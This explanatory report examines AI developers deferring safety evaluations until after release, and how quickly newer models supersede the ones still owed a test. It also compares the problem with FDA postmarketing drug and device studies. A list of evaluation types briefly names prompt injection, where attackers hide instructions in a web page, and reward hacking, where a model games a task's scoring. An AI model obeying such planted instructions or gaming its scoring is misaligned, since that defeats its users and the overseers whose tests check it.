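# Rapid Model Succession and Deferred AI Safety Evaluations

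## What a deferred evaluation is and how a new model can overtake it

A deferred evaluation is a safety test of an AI model, or a written report of one, that the developer promises to provide after people have started using the model. The models are large general-purpose ones, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Developers often publish safety results on the day a model comes out, but sometimes they release the model first and say that the results will follow.

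One worry about this arrangement is that developers release new models quickly, so a newer model may have replaced the old one by the time the promised work is due. The staff who would run the test now have the new model to test, journalists and customers ask about the new model, and a report on the old one would interest far fewer people. The promise may then lapse without anyone remarking on it. This account of the incentives is plausible, but it combines several claims, some of which could be true while others are false. Checking them requires defined terms, because words like "model" and "replaced" each have more than one meaning in this field.

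### What the tests cover and where the results appear

A safety evaluation tests a model on tasks meant to bring out harmful behaviour or dangerous abilities, and scores the responses. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the science led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, lists capability evaluations among risk management practices. It says they are used "to assess potentially dangerous behaviours", as quoted by IISD, a sustainable development think tank.

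In practice "a safety evaluation" means a batch of quite different tests. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), on the model Claude Opus 4.1, gives a fair idea of the range:

- Single requests that break the developer's rules, and next to them harmless requests. (A model that refused everything would get full marks on the rule-breaking requests and fail the harmless ones.)
- Child safety and bias, including political bias.
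- Misuse of a model that can operate a computer or write and run code, and resistance to prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page.
- An automated audit for behaviour that the developer did not intend, and tests for reward hacking, which means gaming the scoring of a task instead of doing the task.
- Tests under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules on which safeguards a model needs as its abilities become more dangerous.

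A developer can run nearly all of these tests before release and defer one. So a promise usually concerns a particular test, and a long safety document does not by itself show whether the developer kept that promise.

That document is the system card, which some developers call a model card, and it describes a model's capabilities, tests and risks from the developer's perspective. System cards have no single format. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that OpenAI's card for GPT-5 is forty pages long and Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 is more than two hundred. The closest thing to an agreed list of contents is in the voluntary commitments that Google and other leading AI companies signed at the White House in July 2023. In the passage quoted in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), the companies agreed to report the safety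 evaluations they had conducted, including any on dangerous capabilities that they could responsibly disclose. They also agreed to report significant limits on performance, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The pledge covered only major public releases more powerful than the state of the art at the time.

A developer can defer a safety test or only the report on it. When Fortune asked about the missing model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro in April 2025, a Google DeepMind spokesperson said the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". If that is accurate, the company had its results and only the public was waiting for them. Deferring the test itself is plainly worse, because people then use the model before anyone has the results. Outsiders mostly have to take the developer's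 word for which of the two was deferred.

### Which model is "the model"?

A promise to evaluate a model has to refer to something, and the names that developers use refer at several levels.

The broadest term is the family, a product line such as GPT-5. A version is a separately released model, such as GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6. A snapshot is narrower still, one fixed copy with its own identifier. Outside software sends requests to a model through the developer's interface, or API, and a request containing `gpt-5-2025-08-07` specifies the GPT-5 snapshot with that date. OpenAI states on its documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* that snapshots let customers fix one version so that its behaviour stays consistent.

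An alias is a stable name that the provider can point to different snapshots over time. Google, for example, points `gemini-flash-latest` to the new model with every release of the same type, after giving two weeks' notice by email. A customer can therefore be using a different model in June than in May without changing any code.

A model's name alone does not show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. In Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias that points to the most recent dated snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, while `claude-sonnet-4-6`, which has the same format, is itself a snapshot. Anthropic describes confusion on this point as common. The weights behind a given identifier (the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds) stay fixed. However, Anthropic can still change the safety classifiers (filters that screen requests and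 answers) or the router that directs traffic, and behaviour may shift slightly as a result.

These distinctions matter for promises about evaluations. A developer announces a version, its evaluators test one or more snapshots, and the public may reach the model through an alias, so an evaluation "of GPT-5" could refer to any of several things.

### Superseded models and retired models

A version is superseded when the developer recommends a newer one in its place, and retired when the developer stops serving it. Retirement can come months or years later, and the older model may still have many users in the meantime.

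Developers do not publish a status called "superseded", so an outsider has to infer it from their recommendations. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Models* recommended GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship, to developers who were unsure where to start. OpenAI's newer guide, *Using GPT-6*, lists GPT-6 Astra as the latest model. That change is enough to count GPT-5.6 Sol as superseded as the flagship, whether or not customers can still use it. A higher version number is not reliable evidence that one model has superseded another. *Using GPT-6* also lists GPT-6.1 Sol, but that model is cheaper and performs slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra, so it should not count as Astra's successor.

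The official terms for a model's status describe how close it is to being switched off, not whether a newer model has overtaken it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* classes models as active, legacy (no more updates), deprecated (still working, with a recommended replacement and a retirement date) or retired (requests to it fail). Many of Anthropic's models are "active" at once, including some that newer models have overtaken. OpenAI's *Deprecations* uses similar terms, with "shut down" for the last stage.

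A model can remain available long after newer ones supersede it. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down the August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, and named GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement. The snapshot will have been available for sixteen months by then, well past the arrival of newer GPT-5 versions. On 18 September 2026 Google restricted its Gemini 2.5 models to existing users and steered new projects to later models. It said the 2.5 models, though now superseded, were "not deprecated" and would be served until further notice. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and Anthropic at least sixty days, because customers have built software on the old models and need time to move.

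Retirement applies only to the developer's own service, and other companies may go on hosting the model. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its API on 20 April 2026, but Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. A developer that keeps the weights can also test a model after retiring it. Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, so its staff could in principle test a retired Claude years afterwards. Outside researchers, however, can lose the access they need for ongoing and comparative studies, which Anthropic itself lists as a downside of retiring a model.

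### Five ways a promise can end

Suppose a developer releases a model called Tern 2 on 3 February 2025. The developer promises a regulator that by 30 April it will publish the results of a test of whether Tern 2 gives a novice real help towards making a biological weapon. On 16 June it releases Tern 3 and recommends it to everyone. It retires Tern 2 on 31 March 2026. That lifespan is realistic, since Anthropic notes that it has deprecated most of its models around a year after release.

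| Outcome | What happens to the Tern 2 test |
|---|---|
| Delivered on time | The developer publishes it on 22 April 2025. |
| Late, but while the model is current | The developer publishes it on 28 May, four weeks late. Tern 2 is still the recommended model. |
| Late, and after a successor | The developer publishes it on 20 August. Tern 3 has been the recommended model for nine weeks, though customers are still using Tern 2. |
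| Formally excused | On 10 July the regulator ends the obligation in writing and gives a reason. |
| Lapsed | The developer never publishes it and the regulator never excuses it. |

An excused promise is easy to confuse with a lapsed one, since in both cases the public gets no test. But a promise is excused only when somebody with authority reviews it and decides that it no longer needs to be kept, and that decision leaves a record. (The US Food and Drug Administration, or FDA, calls an excused study "released", which is confusing in a field where companies release models.) A developer that makes a promise only to the public has no such authority to ask. It can announce that it has changed its mind, which is more honest than silence, but it cannot excuse itself.

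Some cases fit the table less neatly. If the developer had promised the test for 30 September instead, it could have delivered on time and still have been overtaken by Tern 3. A cautious customer would have had to wait until after Tern 3's release for the results. The developer might also publish the same test for Tern 3 and treat the matter as closed. That may be a reasonable use of its evaluators' time, but the Tern 2 test would still be missing.

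It is hard to say when an overdue evaluation should be counted as never done. On 1 May 2025 the Tern 2 test is overdue, and an observer could keep calling it overdue indefinitely. The test can reasonably be called lapsed once the model is retired, because outsiders can then no longer run it themselves through the developer's service. This is only a convention, since the developer could still run the test later. Promises without a date are even harder to classify. A "forthcoming" report cannot strictly be late, so a developer can avoid missing deadlines by not setting any.

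The usual comparison for a deferred evaluation is the postmarketing study, which a drug or device maker must do, or has agreed to do, after the product is on sale. For drugs, the FDA's *Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* describes these studies as gathering further information on safety, efficacy or best use. In both fields, the product reaches users while a question about it is still open and the maker owes an answer. Medicine also has records to check, because the FDA runs a searchable public database of these studies and, as the agency explains, a 1997 law requires makers of approved drugs to report their progress every year.

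### Four questions for the evidence

Whether a new model has overtaken an evaluation depends on which releases count as successors and which dates are compared. Counting every new release would make almost any evaluation look overtaken, so the count should include only versions that replace the tested one as the recommended model. The successor's release can be compared with the date the evaluation was due or the date it was published. A successor that arrives before the due date points to a schedule that was too slow from the start, while one that arrives between the due date and publication points to a missed deadline.

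The claim is that promises lapse because a new model arrives, and the cause is the hardest part to show. A developer that is careless about its reports will miss deadlines whether or not it has a new model coming, so a list of broken promises would not by itself show that new models were the cause. Better evidence would compare promises about superseded models with promises about models that stayed current, or would at least include a developer giving the new model as its reason. Late delivery after a successor's release counts against the claim, because the developer still did the work.

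When a developer fails to complete a deferred evaluation, it is more useful to ask whether anyone has the job of checking, and can act on what they find, than whether anyone notices. A single journalist's article is enough to disprove the claim that nobody notices. The claim is also hard to test, because the only lapses anyone can list are the ones somebody noticed. A lapse that escaped attention can be found only if someone recorded the developer's promise when it was made and later checked whether it was kept.

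A lapse arguably often matters little if the successor is tested. Evaluators' time is scarce, the newest model is usually the most capable, and if the stronger model cannot help with a biological weapon, the weaker one probably can't either. But the old model keeps its users until it is retired and sometimes longer, and the tests cover more than abilities. A newer model may resist prompt injection well because the developer fixed a weakness that the old one still has, in which case a good result for the successor is weak evidence about its predecessor. The argument also depends on the successor being tested. A developer that defers each test until after release, and drops it when the next version comes out, could make the same excuse every time and never test anything.

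## The timing argument and what release dates show

Medical researchers faced this problem long before AI developers did. In 1987 the health economist Martin Buxton remarked that it always seems too early to evaluate a new technique "until suddenly, unfortunately, it's too late", as Blencowe and Blazeby quote him in *Beyond Buxton*. Surgical researchers call this Buxton's law, according to *The challenges faced in the design, conduct and analysis* (Cook, 2009).

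While surgeons are still changing a new operation every few months, a trial looks premature because its results may describe a version nobody performs any more. But a randomised trial needs doctors who are unsure which treatment is better (trialists call this equipoise), and by the time the operation stops changing much, many surgeons have made up their minds. The standard example is keyhole gallbladder surgery, which much of the profession had adopted before the main trials began. Those trials found no benefit over operating through a small incision. An older operation, which tied off an artery in the chest to relieve angina, was popular until two small trials found it no better than sham surgery. Cook notes that those trials came some 20 years after surgeons first proposed the operation.

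Surgery is only partly comparable to AI. In surgery, it becomes too late to evaluate a new technique once people have grown attached to it, whereas a deferred AI evaluation comes too late when people have moved on to another model. A developer that keeps a model's weights can also test it at any time, without needing anyone to be in equipoise. The "too early" half of Buxton's law applies better to AI, because a slow and thorough study of a product that keeps changing risks describing an old version.

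### Tracker studies

In *Trials and fast changing technologies* (2000), Lilford, Braunholtz and colleagues argued that researchers should start testing while the technology is still changing, using a design they called a tracker trial. Their example was the stent graft, a fabric tube that doctors fix inside a weakened section of the aorta as an alternative to open surgery. New systems and changes to old ones were appearing almost monthly.

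A tracker trial begins with several of the new devices, each compared with the standard operation. Surgeons assign patients at random among the treatments they consider reasonable alternatives. A committee revises the plan often, adding devices as they appear and removing those that surgeons have abandoned. Nobody can know in advance how many devices will appear, so the trial has no fixed number of patients and no end date. The statisticians also pool results across devices that share a feature, such as the same metal, so that patients with any of those devices provide some evidence about it.

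Lilford and colleagues wrote an imaginary history to show how this might go:

- In 2000 the researchers start to analyse the data and revise the plan every quarter, publishing the results.
- In 2001 three older devices with poor results fall out of use, and the committee drops them.
- In 2002 an analysis across several devices finds that one material does badly in the medium term. Doctors stop fitting it, and they recall and check the patients who already have it.
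- By 2003 two devices lead the field, and the trial continues as a comparison between them.

The 2002 finding would have been useful even if newer devices had replaced every device in the analysis, because patients were still carrying the material.

The design makes the results for any single version much less certain. Most surgeons are familiar with only a few of the devices, so comparisons between new devices are usually not randomised. Early results come from small samples. The researchers also abandon the usual thresholds for statistical significance because they think that, when new candidates arrive quickly, it is better to reject an unpromising one early than to keep collecting proof. The funder has to pay for a study of unknown length, and the committee has to weigh patients' interest in dropping a poor device quickly against the money its maker has spent developing it.

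Cook reported in 2009 that nobody had yet run a full tracker trial, although the UK trials of stent grafts had adopted some of its features. Researchers have since put part of the idea into practice by running trials that add new treatments partway through. In digital health, *Trials of Intervention Principles* similarly argues that researchers should test the principle behind a health app and let its makers keep improving the software, because a trial of one frozen version often validates a tool that is out of date by publication.

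For AI models, the equivalent of a tracker study would be a standing set of safety tests run on every version, with each result published as it comes in. Comparing versions would be easier than comparing surgical devices, because an evaluator can put the same questions to both models. A patient usually receives only one device, so researchers need random assignment to make the comparison fair. Pooling results across versions is harder, because it assumes that the versions are alike in the ways that matter, and a result for one model may not hold for the next.

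### The arithmetic of replacement

Suppose a developer releases a model and promises to evaluate it in *d* weeks. The chance that it will still be the recommended model then depends on how often the developer releases new versions.

The simplest assumption is a constant rate of replacement, meaning that a model that has lasted twenty weeks faces the same risk of replacement in the coming week as one that came out yesterday. Radioactive atoms decay in this way. Let *h* be the number of weeks in which newer versions replace half of all models. Every further *h* weeks halves the number still current, so the chance that a given model is current after *d* weeks is:

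P = 2^(−d/h)

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has published a figure that looks suitable for *h*. Its Capabilities Index combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests of ability) into one score per model. Epoch measured how long each top-scoring model kept its lead. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. The next 17 models to lead, up to June 2026, did so for a median of about seven weeks, and none led for as long as 100 days.

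With *h* = 7, the formula gives a 67% chance that a model is still current after 4 weeks, 28% after 13 weeks and 8% after 26 weeks. At that rate, a model will probably be replaced before a report promised in three months is due, and very probably before one promised in six months.

However, a model can lose the top place in an index before its developer replaces it, and a developer can replace a model with one that never takes the lead. GPT-5 led for 61 days, until OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro, a stronger variant sold alongside it. GPT-5's successor, GPT-5.1, arrived after 98 days and never led the index, because it scored slightly lower than GPT-5 (149.84 against 150.00). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 also replaced their predecessors without taking the lead, since OpenAI's Pro models scored higher. Epoch counts any increase in score as a change of leader, and it notes that several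 leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant differences. The seven-week figure therefore reflects competition among all developers, and it could be too short or too long as an estimate of how quickly any one of them replaces its models.

### Release dates at three developers

A better estimate uses each developer's own releases. The table gives the number of days between each model's release and its successor's.

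| Developer | Days until the successor came out |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5: 98; GPT-5.1: 28; GPT-5.2: 84; GPT-5.4: 49 |
| Anthropic | Opus 4: 75; Opus 4.1: 111; Opus 4.5: 73; Opus 4.6: 70; Opus 4.7: 42; Opus 4.8: 57; Opus 5: 60 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 154; Gemini 3 Pro: 93 |

The release dates up to June 2026 come from Epoch AI's list of models. The dates for Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 are inferred from Anthropic's deprecation page, which sets each recent Opus model's earliest possible retirement date exactly one year after its release. On that pattern, Opus 5 came out on 24 July 2026 and Opus 5.5 on 22 September.

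OpenAI's row ends with the release of GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026. The company then replaced its flagship twice more in 133 days, with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which it began to roll out on 3 September. Altogether, OpenAI made six replacements in 392 days, or one every 65 days on average. Anthropic made seven in 488 days, or one every 70 days.

Google released Pro models more slowly, at intervals of 22 and 13 weeks. By mid-June 2026, when Epoch's list ends, Gemini 3.1 Pro had been Google's newest Pro model for 117 days. The 22-week interval is an underestimate because it starts from the stable release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, and Google had offered previews before that.

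These numbers depend on which releases count as successors. Buxton raised the same problem for surgery in his chapter of *Surgical Research and Development in the NHS* (Johnston and Sussex, 2000), asking when a variation in a procedure becomes important enough to evaluate separately. The table leaves out GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model from February 2026. Including it would split GPT-5.2's 84-day interval into intervals of 56 and 28 days. The table also leaves out Claude Fable 5, which scored higher than Opus 4.8 and came out twelve days after it. Fable 5 looks like a separate product line, because Anthropic kept releasing Opus models after it and names Opus 4.8 as the replacement for Opus 4 and Opus 4.1.

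Releases also come at more regular intervals than the formula's constant rate implies. At a constant rate, a few models would last a very long time and pull the average interval up to about 1.44 times the median. For Anthropic, the average and the median are both 70 days. In Epoch's data, the sixteen completed leads after GPT-4's lead have an average of 49 days, which is also roughly their median. Counting actual cases is therefore safer, and the last column below uses the eleven OpenAI and Anthropic intervals in the table above.

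| Evaluation due after | Formula, h = 7 weeks | Formula, h = 10 weeks | Models still current in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 67% | 76% | 10 of 11 |
| 13 weeks | 28% | 41% | 2 of 11 |
| 26 weeks | 8% | 16% | 0 of 11 |

Eleven intervals is a small sample, but the pattern is fairly clear. An evaluation due within a month would have arrived while the model was current for every model except GPT-5.1, where it would have been due on the day GPT-5.2 came out. An evaluation due after three months would usually have arrived too late, and one due after six months always would have. The formula therefore overestimates the chance that an evaluation with a short deadline will arrive too late, and underestimates that chance for long deadlines.

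These figures show only that a successor often comes out before the promised work is due, not whether the developer then drops the work. But they are relevant to how much sympathy a developer deserves. Outsiders have to guess from past intervals, while a developer knows its own release plans and can usually tell when it makes a promise whether a new model is likely to come out before the due date.

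### How long an evaluation takes

Some evaluations can be finished within a month. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced the finding about GPT-4's lead on 8 July, and the underlying data include a score for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released about three weeks earlier, on 16 June. Epoch saves time by combining its own tests with scores that developers and benchmark creators report, so an evaluator who ran every test from scratch might need longer.

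A study with human participants is slower because researchers have to recruit them. The promised test of Tern 2, the imaginary model in the previous section, is such a study, since it measures whether a novice gets real help from the model. Medical trials are slower still. *Rapid, responsive, relevant (R3) research* estimates that a randomised trial takes about 5.5 years from the first enrolment to publication, and at least seven years from the grant application. A developer releasing a new model every ten weeks would release nearly thirty versions in 5.5 years. AI evaluations rarely need to follow people for years, so this is an extreme case, but at that pace of release, a deadline that is normal in medicine would be far too long.

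The practical difficulty is with tests that take two or three months. A developer can run automated tests before release or soon afterwards, so a deferred test has a fair chance of being one of the slow ones. Slow tests are the most likely to be unfinished when a successor is released.

### How long superseded models stay available

A model can stay in use long after its successor is released. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 and superseded it 75 days later, but kept serving it for another 314 days, until 15 June 2026. Opus 4.1 was current for 111 days and then available for another 254. Claude Sonnet 4.5, superseded in February 2026, is due to retire on 30 November, 286 days after its successor came out.

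An evaluation can still be useful after a model's successor is released. Suppose Anthropic had promised to evaluate Opus 4 within 26 weeks of its release. The evaluation would have been due on 20 November 2025, fifteen weeks after Opus 4.1 came out but nearly seven months before Anthropic retired Opus 4. Customers would have had plenty of time to act on a bad result.

The retirement dates that developers publish in advance can be misleading because some are only minimums. In October 2025, Anthropic's deprecation page listed Claude 3 Haiku as active, with retirement "not sooner than" 7 March 2025, seven months earlier. Anthropic retired the model on 20 April 2026, more than a year after that minimum. Anthropic's dates also cover only the platforms it operates, since Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud set their own retirement schedules for Claude models.

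New releases do indirectly shorten the life of old models. Anthropic says it retires old models to free capacity for new ones. It retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, and *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* also cites the cost and complexity of keeping past models available to the public.

It would be more useful to know how many people still use the old versions. Anthropic lets each customer export a record of its own usage by model, so the company can presumably work out what share of all requests goes to superseded models. Outsiders have to rely on indirect signs, such as a notice from Make, a service that businesses use to automate workflows across different software. In *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, Make warned customers that any workflow still using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date. Make probably thought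 some customers still used those models, but the notice doesn't indicate how many.

Usage probably also depends on how customers reach the model, because an alias can move them to a new version automatically. Abraham and Bucknall give the example of `deepseek-chat`, a name that has worked continuously since May 2024 while the Chinese developer DeepSeek changed the version behind it several times. When such a name switches to a new version, the old one could lose nearly all of its users in a day.

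### When a late evaluation is still worth having

Whether a late evaluation is worth doing depends on what people could still do with the result. A rough formula for its expected value is:

V = p × a × (U + S)

*p* is the chance that the evaluation finds a serious, previously unknown problem, and *a* is the chance that somebody who can fix or limit the problem does so. *U* is the harm this would prevent among people still using the old model, and *S* is the harm it would prevent in the successor, which may have the same problem. The evaluation is worth doing if *V* is greater than the evaluation's cost. *Prioritisation and design of clinical trials* recommends that medical researchers take a similar approach, judging a trial by the value of the evidence it adds and adding a new treatment to a running trial if that would make the evidence more valuable.

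None of these quantities is easy to measure. But because *p* and *a* multiply everything else, a late evaluation has no value if nobody can act on it, even if millions of people still use the model. If *p* and *a* are both reasonably high, a late evaluation can be valuable for the successor alone.

The value of *U* falls as people leave the old model, and Tern 2 gives an idea of how fast. Take the case where the developer promised results by 30 April 2025 and published them on 20 August, nine weeks after Tern 3 came out. If use of Tern 2 was steady until Tern 3 arrived and then halved every eight weeks until retirement, about 59% of Tern 2's total use was still to come on 30 April, but only about 16% on 20 August. So the delay removed most, but not all, of the benefit to Tern 2's users. The eight-week figure is invented, and the result is sensitive to it. If use halved every four weeks, about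 5% would remain on 20 August, and if it halved every sixteen weeks, about 30% would.

A developer that still serves a model can tighten the filters around it, warn customers or bring forward its retirement. Once the developer retires the model, any other company that hosts it has to decide how to respond to problems. If somebody finds a serious flaw in a Claude model that Anthropic has retired but Amazon still serves through Bedrock, the decision is Amazon's.

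The most uncertain part is whether findings about one model apply to its successor. In Lilford and colleagues' imaginary history, the finding about one material helped the patients who already had it and changed which devices doctors fitted afterwards. Similarly, a flaw that comes from training methods the developer has reused might carry over to a new model. But a successor also gives people a reason to dismiss bad results. *Rapid, responsive, relevant (R3) research* mentions SAMMPRIS, a trial that reported negative results for a stent treatment. One explanation for those results was that stents and surgical procedures had improved substantially since the trial began. That may well be right, but the only way to find out is to test the newer stents.

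The formula also helps to assess the argument that a lapse is harmless if the developer properly tests the successor. That test addresses *S*, and a reassuring result on dangerous abilities also lowers *p* for the older model. But the argument omits *U*. If an alias has moved almost everyone to the new version, *U* is close to zero and the lapse probably does little harm. The argument is much weaker for a model like Opus 4, which Anthropic served for ten months after its successor came out.

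The successor's test also has to arrive in time to be useful. A developer could release a model every ten weeks, publish each evaluation thirteen weeks after release as promised, and still never give users results for the current model, because each report would arrive three weeks after the next model came out. If the developer cut the delay to four weeks, users would have results for the current model six weeks out of every ten. With a delay *d* and a release interval *T*, users have these results 1 − d/T of the time, or never if *d* is at least *T*. At the average pace of Anthropic's Opus releases, an evaluator would have to publish within five weeks for users to have results on the current model even half the time.

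## What happened to promised studies of drugs and medical devices

For more than twenty years the FDA has published annual figures on drug companies' postmarketing studies. These figures give a rough estimate of how often a promised study ends because the product has left the market or nobody needs the answer any more. Deferred AI evaluations could end for the same reasons. Medical devices are a closer comparison with AI models than drugs are, because manufacturers redesign them often, but the device records are harder to interpret.

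### How the FDA closes a drug study

The FDA distinguishes between requirements, which are studies a company is legally required to conduct, and commitments, which are studies it agrees to in writing without being legally required to. According to the FDA, the company must send yearly progress reports on both until the agency confirms in writing that the company has fulfilled its obligations or no longer has them. A company therefore can't end an obligation by staying silent or abandoning the study. If it stops a study early and sends no final report, the FDA lists the study as "terminated" but still counts it as open.

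Only two statuses close a study. "Fulfilled" means that the company sent a final report and the FDA was satisfied with it. "Released" means that the FDA excused the company from the study. The FDA says on its website that it does this when a study is no longer feasible or "would no longer provide useful information". The FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms*, which covers the year to September 2024, adds a third ground, that the company has formally withdrawn the drug's application.

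Dropping a promised study because it would no longer provide useful information is the closest parallel in drug regulation to the argument that a new AI model makes testing the old one pointless. In 2017, FDA officials defended such decisions by citing scientific advances, changes in standards of care and new clinical information (Mezher, 2017, *FDA Disputes Article Highlighting Lackluster Oversight of Postmarketing Studies*). If doctors have moved on to a better drug, patients may not want to join a trial of the old one, and few people would use the result. But a study could also become unnecessary while the drug is still selling well, because other research has answered the question.

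A study can also stay open for years without anyone being at fault. The FDA approves some treatments for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear exposure on animal data, because deliberately exposing people would be unethical. The company must still study the treatment in people, but it can do so only if an emergency occurs, and the study stays open until then. Eighteen such studies were open and on schedule in September 2024.

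### How often companies finish

The longest follow-up covers 1,553 studies that were open at the FDA's main drug centre on 27 September 2007, when a new law gave the agency more power over them. The FDA report *The Seventeenth Review of the Backlog of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* shows that by the end of 2024, companies had fulfilled 1,119 of these studies, the FDA had excused them from 406, and 28 were still open.

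*The Fate of FDA Postapproval Studies* (Woloshin, Schwartz and colleagues, 2017) examined 614 more recent studies, 296 from 2009 and 318 from 2010. According to the paper, as quoted by Mezher, companies had completed 54% after five to six years, another 25% were delayed or ongoing, and 20% had not started. The trade magazine Drug Topics reversed the main figure, reporting that 54% had not been completed. The 20% combines 5% that were still pending with 15% that the FDA had excused. Drug Topics describes the 15% as a share of the unfinished studies, but the percentages add up only if it is a share of all 614, or about 92 studies.

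The table compares these two groups with two later ones. The 2017 figures come from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, and the 2018 figures come from the FDA's report for 2024.

| Studies | Status as of | Completed | Excused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,553 open in September 2007 | End of 2024 | 72% | 26% |
| 614 set in 2009 and 2010 | Five to six years later | 54% | 15% |
| Requirements set in fiscal 2017 | Fiscal 2023 | 51% | 21% |
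| 316 requirements set in fiscal 2018 | September 2024 | 35% | 20% |

The 26% for the oldest group may be a little high. A study the company finished quickly was less likely to be open on that day in 2007, so slow studies are overrepresented in the group. Congress had also told the FDA to look for old studies it should eliminate, and the number of excused studies rose from 47 to 146 between the first and second annual reviews. The figures for the newer groups will probably rise because many of those studies are still open. A fair guess is that the FDA eventually excuses about a fifth to a quarter of drug studies.

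FDA officials disputed the analysis by Woloshin and colleagues, saying that it mixed requirements with commitments, ignored justified delays, and counted as "not started" some studies that could have started and then ended early. By the officials' own count, 88% of requirements were on schedule in 2015. These objections affect how poorly companies appear to have performed, but they don't change the number of studies the FDA excused.

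Later research is more favorable to the companies. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *Study* that Maximilian Siebert of the Harvard-MIT Center for Regulatory Science and colleagues examined 370 drugs approved from 2016 to 2023. The drugs had 88 safety or efficacy trials attached at approval. By the end of 2023, companies had completed 76 of these trials and published results for 67 of the 76, though less often for safety trials (75%) than for efficacy trials (94%). These findings are compatible with the much lower figures in the table because the FDA sets about 300 requirements a year, so 88 trials over eight years are a small and probably unusual selection, and because a trial can be complete long before the FDA accepts the final report.

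Drug companies finish voluntary studies more often than compulsory ones. By September 2024, they had fulfilled 69% of the 100 voluntary commitments from fiscal 2018, compared with 35% of that year's requirements. The most likely explanation is that the compulsory studies are harder. Just over half of the overdue requirements are studies in children, which often can't begin until the company has safety data from adults. Still, the record on commitments is encouraging for AI, where most promises are voluntary. Drug companies kept most of their commitments even though the law required only the yearly report, not the study itself.

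### Why the FDA excuses studies

The FDA excuses studies for several reasons, so the share it excuses is higher than the share overtaken by new products. In the year to September 2024, it closed 237 study requirements. Companies had fulfilled 156 of them. The FDA excused another 19 but replaced each with a revised requirement, so those questions were still open. It excused the remaining 62, or 26%, because the study was no longer feasible or the company had withdrawn the drug.

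That 26% is the closest thing to an answer in the drug records, and it is best read as a maximum because the FDA combines infeasible studies and withdrawn drugs in one figure. A study can become infeasible while the drug is still on sale, for instance because too few patients will take part. The report has no separate figure for studies that would no longer be useful, so it doesn't show how often a better treatment made the question obsolete.

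Woloshin and colleagues described a study that the FDA had excused even though its question still seemed important. The FDA had required a study of whether nursing mothers could safely use Stelara, a psoriasis drug, but later excused the company from doing it. Drug Topics reports that the agency did not say why, and that the researchers pointed out that many women with psoriasis are of childbearing age. The FDA may have had a sound reason, such as too few volunteers, but it doesn't publish its reasoning in such cases. Woloshin and colleagues asked it to start.

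Studies also ran late for drugs that were still on the market. More than six years after Gilenya was approved, its maker had not finished a required trial of a lower dose because it struggled to recruit patients. The drug earned $2.8 billion in that time. The FDA required two studies of the cancer drug Folotyn when it approved the drug in 2009. In July 2017, one was late after several missed deadlines and the other was still running.

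Weak enforcement may also explain some of the delays. The FDA has had the power to fine companies over these studies since the 2007 law, but a spokesperson confirmed in 2017 that it had never done so. Mezher searched the FDA's warning letters from 2012 onwards and found only one about a postmarketing requirement, sent to Merck Sharp and Dohme over a study of two diabetes drugs.

### Devices that manufacturers redesign or stop selling

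The best figures on devices are in *Medical Devices* (2015), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. It covers two kinds of study. The FDA orders a postapproval study when it approves a device, to learn, for example, how the device performs over many years. It usually orders a surveillance study later, when a possible safety problem appears. GAO counted the postapproval studies ordered since 2007 and the surveillance studies ordered since 2008, and checked their status in February 2015.

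| Status | Postapproval studies | Surveillance studies |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 62 (20%) | 8 (2%) |
| Ongoing | 225 (72%) | 40 (10%) |
| Inactive | 26 (8%) | 344 (88%) |
| Total ordered | 313 | 392 |

Eight completed studies out of 392 looks like a collapse, but "inactive" covers several very different outcomes:

- Manufacturers combined 108 orders with others, leaving 13 studies to cover all the devices. If the FDA sent one company 22 orders for 22 models of a hip implant, the company could run a single study of all of them, and the FDA would list the other 21 orders as inactive.
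- The FDA terminated 95 because they were no longer relevant, for instance because the manufacturer had changed the use in question.
- It withdrew 12 because the manufacturer had answered the question with data that were already public.
- It classed 129 as "other". In some of these cases the manufacturer had stopped selling the device, in some it was waiting for approval of a redesigned version, and in some another study of the same question was pending.

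The share of orders that ended because the product or the question no longer existed is therefore between 24% (the 95 terminated orders alone) and 57% (those plus all 129 in "other"). Leaving out the 108 combined orders, whose devices were still due to be studied, gives a range of 33% to 79%. GAO did not break down the "other" group, so the range can't be narrowed.

The timing also makes the number of completed studies look worse than it was. The FDA had issued most of the orders in 2011 and 2012, and the law normally allows up to 36 months of surveillance, so many studies would have been nearly finished at best when GAO checked. The eight finished studies had taken 29 months on average. But 19 of the 40 ongoing studies were behind schedule, and those 19 had been running for an average of four years.

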